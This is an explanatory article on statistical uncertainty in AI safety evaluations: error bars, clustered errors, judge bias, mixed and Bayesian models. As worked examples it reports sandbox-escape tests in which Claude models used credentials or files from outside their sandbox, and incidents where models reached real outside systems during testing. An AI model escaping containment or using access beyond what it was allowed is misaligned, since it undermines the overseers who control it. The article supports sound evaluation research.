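# Measurement uncertainty in AI safety evaluations that use model judges and simulation

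## What is measured, and where errors enter

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, such as whether it will help with a dangerous request, mislead a user, or escape the computer environment that confines it. Researchers once wrote most of the questions and read most of the answers themselves, but language models now do much of this work. One model plays the user or builds the scenario, another is the system being tested, and another scores the transcript. The whole process, from test questions to reported score, is called an evaluation pipeline, and its result is often a single percentage. Measurement uncertainty is the study of how far such a result may be from the true value, and why.

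Anthropic published a result of this kind with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company had put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reported that there were more than 1,800 scenarios and that the rate for Sonnet 5.5 was 5.1%. Faisal gave no confidence intervals, but readers can estimate them roughly from the number of scenarios.

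With 1,800 scenarios, the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is three or four scenarios, too small a difference to rank two models on reliably. It is harder to tell whether the 5.1% reflects a real difference.

### The links of the pipeline

In order, the pipeline runs:

questions → simulated surroundings → tested model → judge → aggregation → reported score

Evaluators use only a sample of the possible questions, so the score depends partly on which questions they happen to choose. The sample can also be systematically biased. For example, Anthropic deliberately designs its scenarios to tempt the model, so rates measured on them will not match rates in ordinary use.

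The simulated surroundings are whatever stands in for the real world, such as fake files and tools or a simulated user (a language model playing the human). The tested model may notice that they are fake and behave differently. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a tool for testing whether models sabotage safety research. When they ran real deployment tasks through it, models could not reliably tell these tasks from the original deployment data. But the safety scenarios that the tool generated, which matter most for the score, remained "somewhat recognisable to models".

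The tested model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a sandbox escape in one run and a refusal in another. The judge, a language model or trained classifier, scores some transcripts incorrectly. Combining the verdicts into one number also involves choices. For example, if one sandbox appears in twice as many scenarios as another, a plain average gives it twice the weight.

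### The target quantity

These errors have no definite size until someone defines the target quantity, the exact quantity the score is meant to estimate (statisticians call it the estimand). "How often the model escapes" is not exact enough, as a second Anthropic test from the same month shows. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. By Faisal's account, the newest Claude models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios.

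The measured "escape" rate for the newest Claude models is about 3% to 5%, 21% to 32%, or around 1%, depending on the behaviour counted and the scenarios used. It also depends on the wording of the instructions. When Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points. A usable definition of "escape" would therefore specify the behaviour, the range of scenarios, the instructions and the version of the model, including whether it has the safeguards that ship with released products, which the Siren runs left out.

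### Random error and the standard error

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, which varies from one repetition to the next, but not systematic error, or bias, which stays the same each time.

The usual gauge of random error is the standard error: the standard deviation an estimate would show over many repetitions of the study. For a proportion p found on n independent questions it is

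SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With n = 1,800, the standard error for Mythos 5.2 is √(0.031 × 0.969 / 1,800) = 0.0041, or 0.41 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 3.9%. The 95% means that if one repeated the whole study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value, which can be well below 95%.

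| Model | Rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 2.3% to 3.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.42 | 2.5% to 4.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.52 | 4.1% to 6.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 1.15 | 36.7% to 41.3% |

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference, which is √(SE_A² + SE_B²) for independent results. Opus 5.5 is 0.2 points above Mythos 5.2 (±1.1), a difference too small to distinguish the two. Mythos 5 is 35.9 points above Mythos 5.2 (±2.4), which is too large a difference to be plausibly due to chance. Sonnet 5.5 is 2.0 points above Mythos 5.2 (±1.3), which looks like a real difference if the 1,800 scenarios are independent.

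### Miller's error bars

These formulas are old, but developers were slow to apply them to language models. In November 2024 Evan Miller of Anthropic complained that error bars were still largely missing from question-and-answer evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed treating an evaluation as an experiment that assumes the questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population and estimates the average score over that population. If the target were instead the rate on exactly these 1,800 scenarios, the choice of scenarios would add no uncertainty, and only the model's run-to-run randomness would remain.

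Miller split the score on each question into two parts: the average the model would get over endless repeats of that question, and a random remainder with mean zero. Averaging several runs of each question shrinks the remainder. In Miller's worked example, with right-or-wrong scores and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

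Questions often come in families, such as several about one passage of text. A model that stumbles on one is likely to stumble on its siblings, and a hundred related questions then carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are scores on two different questions from the same family, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. If scores within a family tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another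 reading test.

Sandbox scenarios probably cluster too, since Siren's 1,700-odd scenarios come from only 26 sandboxes. If the separate 1,800-scenario test is built similarly, and clustering inflates its standard errors by more than about one and a half times, the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is no longer distinguishable from zero on the calculation above. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would still be easily distinguishable from zero even if clustering inflated the standard errors by a factor of three, as on DROP.

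Pairing works in the other direction. When two models face the same questions, one can take the difference question by question, and the difficulty they share cancels. With r as the correlation between the two models' scores,

SE²(difference) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular evaluations. Rare misbehaviour may well correlate less, but even with a correlation of 0.7, the difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 would be 0.2 points, plus or minus 0.6.

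Miller also showed how to calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, takes about 969 independent questions under the paper's example assumptions. By the same method, distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% takes about 120,000 scenarios per model without pairing, or about half that with pairing and a correlation of 0.5.

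Miller's equations take the scores as given, with no term for a judge that marks a wrong answer right. If the judge's verdict on the same answer varies between readings, that variation goes into the random remainder, and the standard error includes at least part of it. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the mistake goes into the question's average, and the confidence interval converges on the judge's average verdict, which may differ from the true average. Regression models of scores, which UK AISI and the US standards institute NIST have used, can include a separate term for graders. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes slightly lower election-integrity results as "within the margin of error". If that margin comes from formulas like Miller's, it covers random variation in questions and answers but not consistent scoring errors.

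### Judge errors in a two-by-two table

As an invented example, suppose people check a judge's verdicts on 1,000 transcripts, and assume for now that the people are always right. These transcripts form a human-labelled sample, which is a set of outputs that both people and the judge have scored.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks positive | 36 | 24 | 60 |
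| Judge marks negative | 4 | 936 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive (36 of 40, or 90%). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative (936 of 960, or 97.5%). Precision is the share of positive marks that are correct (36 of 60, or only 60%). Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.875 here. A judge that marked 30% of transcripts positive at random would have a sensitivity of 30%, a specificity of 70%, and a J of zero, and its verdicts would carry no information.

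This is a fairly good judge, and it reports a rate of 6% where the truth is 4%. In general,

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

At a true rate of 40%, the same judge would report 37.5%. It overstates the rate of rare behaviour and understates the rate of common behaviour, so the measured gap between the two models shrinks from 36 points to 31.5. Precision rises from 60% to 96% with no change in the judge, because precision depends on how common positives are. A precision figure from one set of transcripts therefore does not apply to a set where positives are more or less common.

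Adding more questions does not help. The next table uses a true rate of 4% throughout, the same judge as above, and intervals from the ordinary formula.

| Transcripts | Typical 95% interval | Coverage of the true 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% to 10.7% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% to 7.5% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 5.5% to 6.5% | practically 0% |

With 100 transcripts, the interval is so wide that it usually contains the true value despite the judge's bias, but with 10,000 it is narrow and misses the true value. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, calls for better metrology (the science of measurement) so that measurements of AI risk become "precise and repeatable". With 10,000 transcripts, the biased judge meets both criteria but lacks validity, which the statement defines separately as how well a tool measures what it is supposed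 to measure.

Pairing doesn't protect against differences in judge accuracy either, because it cancels only the difficulty of the questions. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 97.5% on one model's transcripts and 98.5% on another's, perhaps because one model writes more clearly about what it is doing. Two models with the same true rate of 4% would then score 6.0% and 5.0%, a spurious gap five times the published one between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. False positives distort low rates the most. A scorer that wrongly marked one innocent transcript in fifty would produce a rate of about 2% for a model that never misbehaved.

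In practice, nobody has the complete table. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company's first search, carried out by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts with internet access that included one of the four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

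As a detector of incidents, the first scan has very low precision, which is tolerable when a second stage follows. Its sensitivity is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many incidents remain unfound. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of high sensitivity. Two stages with a combined sensitivity of 50% would find all four one time in sixteen, and earlier searches had already found these incidents, so they may be easier to detect than the rest.

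### Two meanings of calibration

In metrology, calibrating an instrument means checking it against a reference, for example by putting a known weight on a scale and noting the reading. Comparing a judge with a human-labelled sample is calibration in this sense, which is why many papers call the sample a calibration set. The comparison gives an estimate of the judge's errors, which can be used to correct results or be entered in an uncertainty budget, a table of every source of error and its size.

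In forecasting and machine learning, calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the transcripts that a judge rates as 70% likely to be positive should turn out positive.

A judge can be calibrated in the forecasters' sense and still be useless. If 4% of transcripts are positive and the judge assigns each one a probability of 4%, it is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish positive transcripts from negative ones. This kind of calibration is also lost when the proportion of positives changes. Suppose the judge in the two-by-two table assigned a probability of 60% to every transcript it marked positive. That would be correct if 4% of transcripts were truly positive. If 40% were, 96% of its positive marks would be right, and 60% would be far too low.

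## Questions, repeated runs and graders: the NIST and UK AISI regression models

A regression treats each score as a sum of effects, such as the tested model's capability, the question's difficulty and the judge's strictness, and estimates them all together from the same data. NIST has published a regression for AI evaluations that accounts for questions and repeated runs. UK AISI has published one that also accounts for the judge, which Miller's formulas leave out.

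### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, NIST released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report analyses the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages).

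They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the whole population of similar questions. Miller's formulas estimate generalized accuracy. The average score is a reasonable estimate of either, but the standard error is different for each.

Let p_j be the probability that the tested model gets question j right. With n questions and K runs of each,

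SE²(benchmark) = W / (nK)

SE²(generalized) = B / n + W / (nK)

W is the average of p_j(1 − p_j), which measures how much results vary between runs of the same question. B is the variance of p_j across questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls W the prediction variance and B the data variance. As the number of runs per question grows, the standard error for benchmark accuracy approaches zero, but the standard error for generalized accuracy never falls below √(B/n).

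An example with 200 questions uses Miller's assumption that the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes B = 1/12 and W = 1/6.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | Width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, one run per question | 3.5 | 13.9 |
| Generalized accuracy, ten runs per question | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Benchmark accuracy, ten runs per question | 0.9 | 3.6 |

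NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the same order on GPQA-Diamond. The simple average with the ordinary standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are much wider than necessary. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Evaluators need at least two runs per question to calculate the narrower intervals from the data alone. A single correct answer is compatible with a p_j of 0.5 or 1, so they cannot separate W from B with only one run per question.

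Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for a developer checking whether an update made a model worse on a fixed set of tests. A claim about how often a model misbehaves in general requires generalized accuracy and a population worth generalizing to. Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, for example, represent only other scenarios that the same designers might have written.

NIST covers evaluation practices in a separate draft, AI 800-2, released in January 2026 and open for comment until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft groups these practices into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Choosing between the two accuracies is part of defining objectives, which comes before running the evaluation.

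### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. It works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has log-odds of 2, and 12% has log-odds of −2. In its simplest form the regression is

log-odds that tested model i gets question j right = β_i + u_j

u_j ~ Normal(0, σ²)

β_i is the ability of tested model i, and u_j is how easy question j is. The β_i are fixed effects, so the regression estimates each one freely. The u_j are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from a population with standard deviation σ. The regression is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect.

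The fitted regression gives both accuracies. For benchmark accuracy, one converts β_i + u_j to a probability for each actual question and averages the results. For generalized accuracy, one averages the probability over the whole normal distribution of u. The averaging matters because log-odds and probabilities are not proportional. If β is 2 and σ is 2, the tested model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is 78%.

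On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar point estimates for generalized accuracy to the two methods without regression, but narrower intervals. To get this precision, the simple form above adds the assumptions that each question is equally hard for all tested models on the log-odds scale and that difficulty is normally distributed across questions. If these assumptions are badly wrong, the interval can be too narrow. NIST notes that the regression also gives evaluators some ways to check these assumptions.

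Which effects a regression treats as random determines what its results generalize to. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had language models answer yes/no questions about 200 research papers. Its regression treats the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so its conclusions extend to other papers but not to other questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), whose tests include the safety benchmark SafetyBench, includes a random effect for each prompt because it used the same prompts under several conditions. For Siren, one would want a random effect for each of the 26 sandboxes as well as for each scenario. This serves roughly the same purpose as Miller's clustered standard errors.

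### What the variance decomposition is for

Splitting the variance into B and W shows evaluators whether to add questions or runs. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, where a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on repeated penguin questions than on repeated fallacies questions, but their performance varied more between the penguin questions. Extra questions are therefore more useful for the penguin task, and extra runs for the fallacies task.

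*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured B and W for a coding benchmark. The intraclass correlation, B / (B + W), ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Compared with a single run, endless repetition would shrink the standard error for generalized accuracy by only 23% at 0.59 and by less than 3% at 0.95. The ratio is only a third in Miller's evenly spread example, which therefore somewhat overstates how much repetition can help on tests like this one.

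The estimated question effects can also reveal problems with a benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In a safety evaluation, a scenario with an extreme estimate would be worth reading because it might have a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction.

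AI 800-3 has limits that matter for safety work. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that its analysis covers only right-or-wrong data. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit what any frequentist method can do. Frequentist methods, including the intervals so far, use only the data and no prior probabilities. Transcripts of AI agents at work also usually need a judge, unlike GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice answers.

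### Adding the judge

Researchers at UK AISI built a regression that evaluates the tested model and the judge together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with simulated data and a fictional researcher called Florence. The work later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Florence has two models, A and B, answer the same 50 open-ended questions. She scores all 100 answers from 1 to 10, and so does a judge. The regression is

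latent score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, the human grader. The model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the judge and Florence is therefore 2β₁, and the difference between the models is 2β₂.

A latent score is a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. The regression also estimates nine cutpoints, which divide that scale into the ten possible scores. For a cutpoint c_k,

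log-odds that the score is k or lower = c_k − latent score

The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so going from 5 to 6 can be a bigger step than going from 9 to 10.

In the simulated data, the estimate of 2β₁ was negative and its 95% credible interval excluded zero, so Florence concludes that her judge marks too low compared with her own grading. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the starting assumptions.) The estimate of 2β₂ was positive and its interval also excluded zero, so she concludes that A is the better model.

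The size of the shortfall is harder to judge because latent units are arbitrary. With cutpoints typical of the ones Dubois and colleagues assume in advance, a latent difference of 1 corresponds to about 1.1 points in the middle of the ten-point scale and about 0.6 points near the top. They suggest that latent differences between −0.18 and 0.18 might count as negligible. In the middle of the scale, a latent difference of 0.18 is about a fifth of a point.

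Florence's conclusion about the models assumes that the judge is equally strict with both. To test that, Dubois and colleagues add an interaction, a separate effect for each pairing of grader and model:

latent score = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model)

Florence's judge belongs to the same model family as model A, so she adds a judge from model B's family. In the simulation, β₃ was positive when judge A scored model A and negative when judge B did, which is what one would expect if judges favour their own family. However, the credible intervals for judge A's treatment of the two models partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a firmer conclusion would need more data.

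An invented set of latent scores shows how the interaction works.

| Grader | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judge A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Judge A scores both models lower than people do, but it marks model B down much more. Compared with people, judge A favours its own family by 0.6, and judge B favours its own by 0.4. If Florence left out the interaction and combined the people's scores with judge A's, she would estimate the gap between the models at about 0.7, while the gap in the people's scores alone is 0.4.

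Without the human row, she would know only that the judges' gaps differ by 1.0. Judge A might be fair and judge B biased, or the other way round. Adding more judges would not settle which, since they may share a bias.

Individual β₃ coefficients should also be read with caution. Adding a constant to all of a judge's β₃ terms and subtracting it from that judge's β₁ leaves every prediction the same, so the data cannot determine either one separately, and their values depend on the starting assumptions. This does not affect differences between gaps, such as those in the last column of the table.

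### Favouring relatives and long answers

Florence's data are simulated, so they show how to detect favouritism but not whether real judges have it. For that, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine language models to 596 prompts, or 5,364 answers in all. The same nine models judged the answers for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and three trained people rated every answer too. The regression was

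judge's rating = judge effect + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative) + effect of the quality being rated + error

The regression includes the human rating because a judge that gives its own answers higher marks may simply write better answers. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the judge effect is zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge would give 0.4 to the one written by another model and 0.65 to its own.

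After the regression controlled for human ratings of quality, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave higher scores to models from the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. All of these models are now old, and the varied results are a reason to measure each new judge's bias instead of assuming a standard figure.

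Length bias works in a similar way. When a grader picks the better of two answers, Dubois and colleagues model the choice as

log-odds of choosing the first answer = β₀ + β₁(pair of models) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × difference in length

Suppose that β₃ is 0.4 per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If two answers are otherwise evenly matched and one is 200 tokens longer, the log-odds of choosing the longer one are 0.8, a probability of 69%. Each grader has its own β₃, so a judge's preference for length can be compared with people's. Longer answers may be better, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased, but it is more suspicious if the judge prefers them much more strongly than people do. In Florence's simulated data, only the judge's length coefficient was clearly positive.

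This works only if length varies within each model's answers. If model A always writes 500 tokens and model B always writes 200, the regression cannot separate a preference for A from a preference for length. Evaluators would need to ask the models for answers of different lengths.

The same regression can explain why graders disagree. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was below zero. Dubois and colleagues then used the regression to simulate scores as if every grader were equally strict, and alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had come from constant differences in how strictly graders scored, which are fairly easy to correct, rather than from erratic judging.

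In simulations, Arawjo found that for many agreement measures used with numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". A small but consistent bias towards one condition barely lowers agreement, but it becomes statistically significant with enough data.

### Fewer than 20 data points

Tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators often have little data. The usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), work poorly with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

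UK AISI's answer is a software package and method called HiBayES. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, say that conventional methods need about 20 to 30 data points per group, while theirs gives stable estimates with fewer. It is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a prior (a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before seeing the data) and uses the data to update it. It is also hierarchical. Each evaluation has its own effect, and these effects come from a shared distribution:

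log-odds of success on evaluation d = θ_d

θ_d ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The average μ and the spread σ have their own priors. Each estimate moves from the value its own data would give towards the shared average, and it moves further if it has little data or σ is small. This is called partial pooling. The estimate for an evaluation with ten results can therefore use information from related evaluations with hundreds.

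In the first example in *HiBayES*, which has plenty of data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The method estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), close to the raw averages. The overall estimate differed much more from the raw average, which is about 78% because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES estimates the average over kinds of task instead of over questions, so it put the overall rate midway between the two domains, with an interval that spanned both. The wide interval is appropriate, since results from two domains provide little information about a third.

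With less data, the prior for σ can determine the result. For example, a model might succeed in 8 of 10 attempts on a new evaluation, while related evaluations average 50%.

| Assumed σ | Most probable success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 77% |

In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability on values below 0.2. The example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed this prior. An evaluator who copied the prior but had only ten answers would treat a score of 8 out of 10 as mostly luck, because ten answers are too few to outweigh it.

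Estimates of rare misbehaviour are even more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. If a model escapes its sandbox in none of 20 runs, the usual normal-approximation formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 runs can't rule out a low escape rate. Bayesian alternatives can avoid this, but their intervals depend on the prior.

| Prior | Median estimate of escape rate | 95% credible interval |
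|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 3% | 0.1% to 16% |
| Log-odds normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 10% | 3% to 24% |
| Rates concentrated near 1% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99) | 0.6% | 0.02% to 3% |

In its examples, HiBayES uses the normal prior in the second row for the overall average. This prior is reasonable for tests of ability, because it puts 95% of the probability on success rates between 12% and 88%. It is a poor choice for escapes, because the interval would exclude a true rate of 1% even though the model never escaped in the test.

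Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that priors give researchers room for choice, but reply that the choices are stated openly, so others can criticise them, and that treating every level of performance as equally likely is often unreasonable. They recommend a prior predictive check, which means simulating results from the prior alone to see whether they look plausible. The check would work here because the simulations would produce escape rates around 50%, and anyone who knew the earlier results would object. Publishing the answer under several priors also makes sense for a safety claim based on 20 runs.

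Simple cases do not require a prior. Bowyer and colleagues found that the 1927 Wilson interval performed about as well as Bayesian intervals for a single model on independent questions. If an outcome occurs on none of 20 questions, the Wilson interval for its rate is 0% to 16%. Hierarchical methods are more useful when data are sparse and grouped by task, domain or grader.

### When the regression is wrong

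A regression can be easy to fit and still describe the data badly. Luettgau and colleagues found an example when they ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A binomial regression fitted these results worse than a beta-binomial one. The binomial regression treats attempts as independent after accounting for the effects included in it, while the beta-binomial allows extra variation in the probability of success.

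Treating repeated attempts as independent can make the standard error very inaccurate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 165 tasks and passes half of them. If all 1,650 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 points. If the model instead passed or failed all ten attempts at each task, the attempts would provide no more information about other tasks than 165 single attempts, and the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 3.9 points. The standard error for benchmark accuracy would be close to zero, because repeating the test would give the same results.

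The regressions above represent a strict or lenient judge as a constant shift in log-odds (or in latent score), but the shift from a judge with fixed error rates depends on the model's true rate. The example judge from the two-by-two table reported 6% for a true rate of 4% and 37.5% for a true rate of 40%. In log-odds, it adds 0.43 for the well-behaved model and subtracts 0.11 for the badly behaved one. A regression with a grader-by-model interaction would detect this difference of about 0.5, which could easily be mistaken for favouritism, although the judge's error rates are the same on both models' transcripts. For yes/no verdicts on rare behaviour, a correction that uses sensitivity and specificity directly fits the problem better.

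Standard methods for comparing regressions only partly protect against using a wrong one. UK AISI's researchers use measures such as WAIC, which estimates how well a regression would predict new data. WAIC can show that one regression predicts better than another, but all the candidates may be wrong in the same way. The simulated Florence example is also limited, because Dubois and colleagues generated its data to suit her regression, and real judges' scores may fit it less well.

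*HiBayES* also proposes a rule that could be misleading with small samples. It treats two models as performing equivalently if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. An interval from five runs may be so wide that it contains almost any other. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check whether the whole interval falls within a range of differences too small to matter, as Dubois and colleagues do for graders.

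### The human reference

All the estimates of judge bias above are relative to human graders, and a RAND study shows how much can depend on who those graders are. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' grades with experts' grades on student essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured error as the average distance from the expert grade, as a share of the grading scale.

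For the biology answers, Dev and colleagues also recruited three research assistants with little training in biology, whose average error was 18.7%. In a simple regression, the error of the best judge, GPT-4.1, was 5.3 points lower (standard error 2.2). When they added an effect for each individual grader, the difference fell to 1.5 points (standard error 2.1) and was no longer significant.

The second result probably answers a different question from the first, although it looks like a more careful version of it. Every grader is either a person or a machine, so a regression with a free effect for each grader cannot also estimate the average difference between people and machines. Statistical software usually handles this by using one grader of each kind as a reference, and the coefficient then compares those two. The published intercept supports this reading, because it fell from 18.7%,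 the assistants' average error, to 13.7%, which is probably the error of a single assistant. If so, the judge clearly beat the average of the three human assistants but did not clearly beat the reference assistant.

Dubois and colleagues' hierarchical version avoids the problem. It treats individual graders as draws from a distribution for their type, so it estimates an average for people, an average for model judges and the variation within each group. Its interval for the human average would be appropriately wide here, because there were only three human graders.

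The judge's instructions also affect its error. On HarmBench, the set of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% with a plain scoring guide and 43.6% with one that a language model had rewritten to be more detailed. A grader effect is therefore specific to the combination of judge and prompt, and evaluators need to estimate it again whenever they change either.

Expert grades are not a perfect reference either. Only one biologist graded each DNA-ordering log. If the experts all miss the same thing, a judge that detects it gets a worse error score, and a regression counts the difference as the judge's bias. Dev and colleagues suspect that incorrect expert labels may already be hiding further improvements on their benchmarks.

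Even purely random human error can create the appearance of bias. Suppose a judge's own answers really are better than other models' by an amount D, and the human ratings measure quality with reliability R, the share of their variance within each group of answers that reflects real differences. The regression in *Play Favorites* would then estimate

apparent self-bias = true self-bias + β × (1 − R) × D

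When quality ratings are noisy, the regression underestimates the effect of quality on the judge's scores and attributes part of the missed effect to favouritism. With β = 0.8, R = 0.5 and D = 0.2, a fair judge would appear to favour itself by 0.08.

This could affect the published results. The human raters in *Play Favorites* had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28, although all three raters agreed 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues argue that alpha is misleading when most ratings are alike. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed clear self-bias, were also among the strongest models in the study, so D was probably positive for them. Their self-bias may well be real, but it is probably smaller than the regression estimate. An evaluator could estimate R from the repeated human ratings and include it in the regression. This would remove the random part of the error but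 not any bias the raters share.

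## A COVID-19 antibody survey: correcting a rate found with an imperfect test

Evaluators who measure rare behaviour with yes/no verdicts can correct the rate they find using a method that epidemiologists developed for medical tests. The method requires only the rate of positive results and the test's sensitivity and specificity. A disputed survey of COVID-19 antibodies from April 2020 shows how the correction works, and how uncertain the corrected rate remains when positives are rare and the specificity is not known precisely.

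### The survey

On 3 and 4 April 2020, a Stanford-led team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus, a sign of past infection. The team recruited adults through Facebook advertisements, let each bring one child, and took blood at three drive-through sites. *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported 50 positive results, a raw rate of 1.5%.

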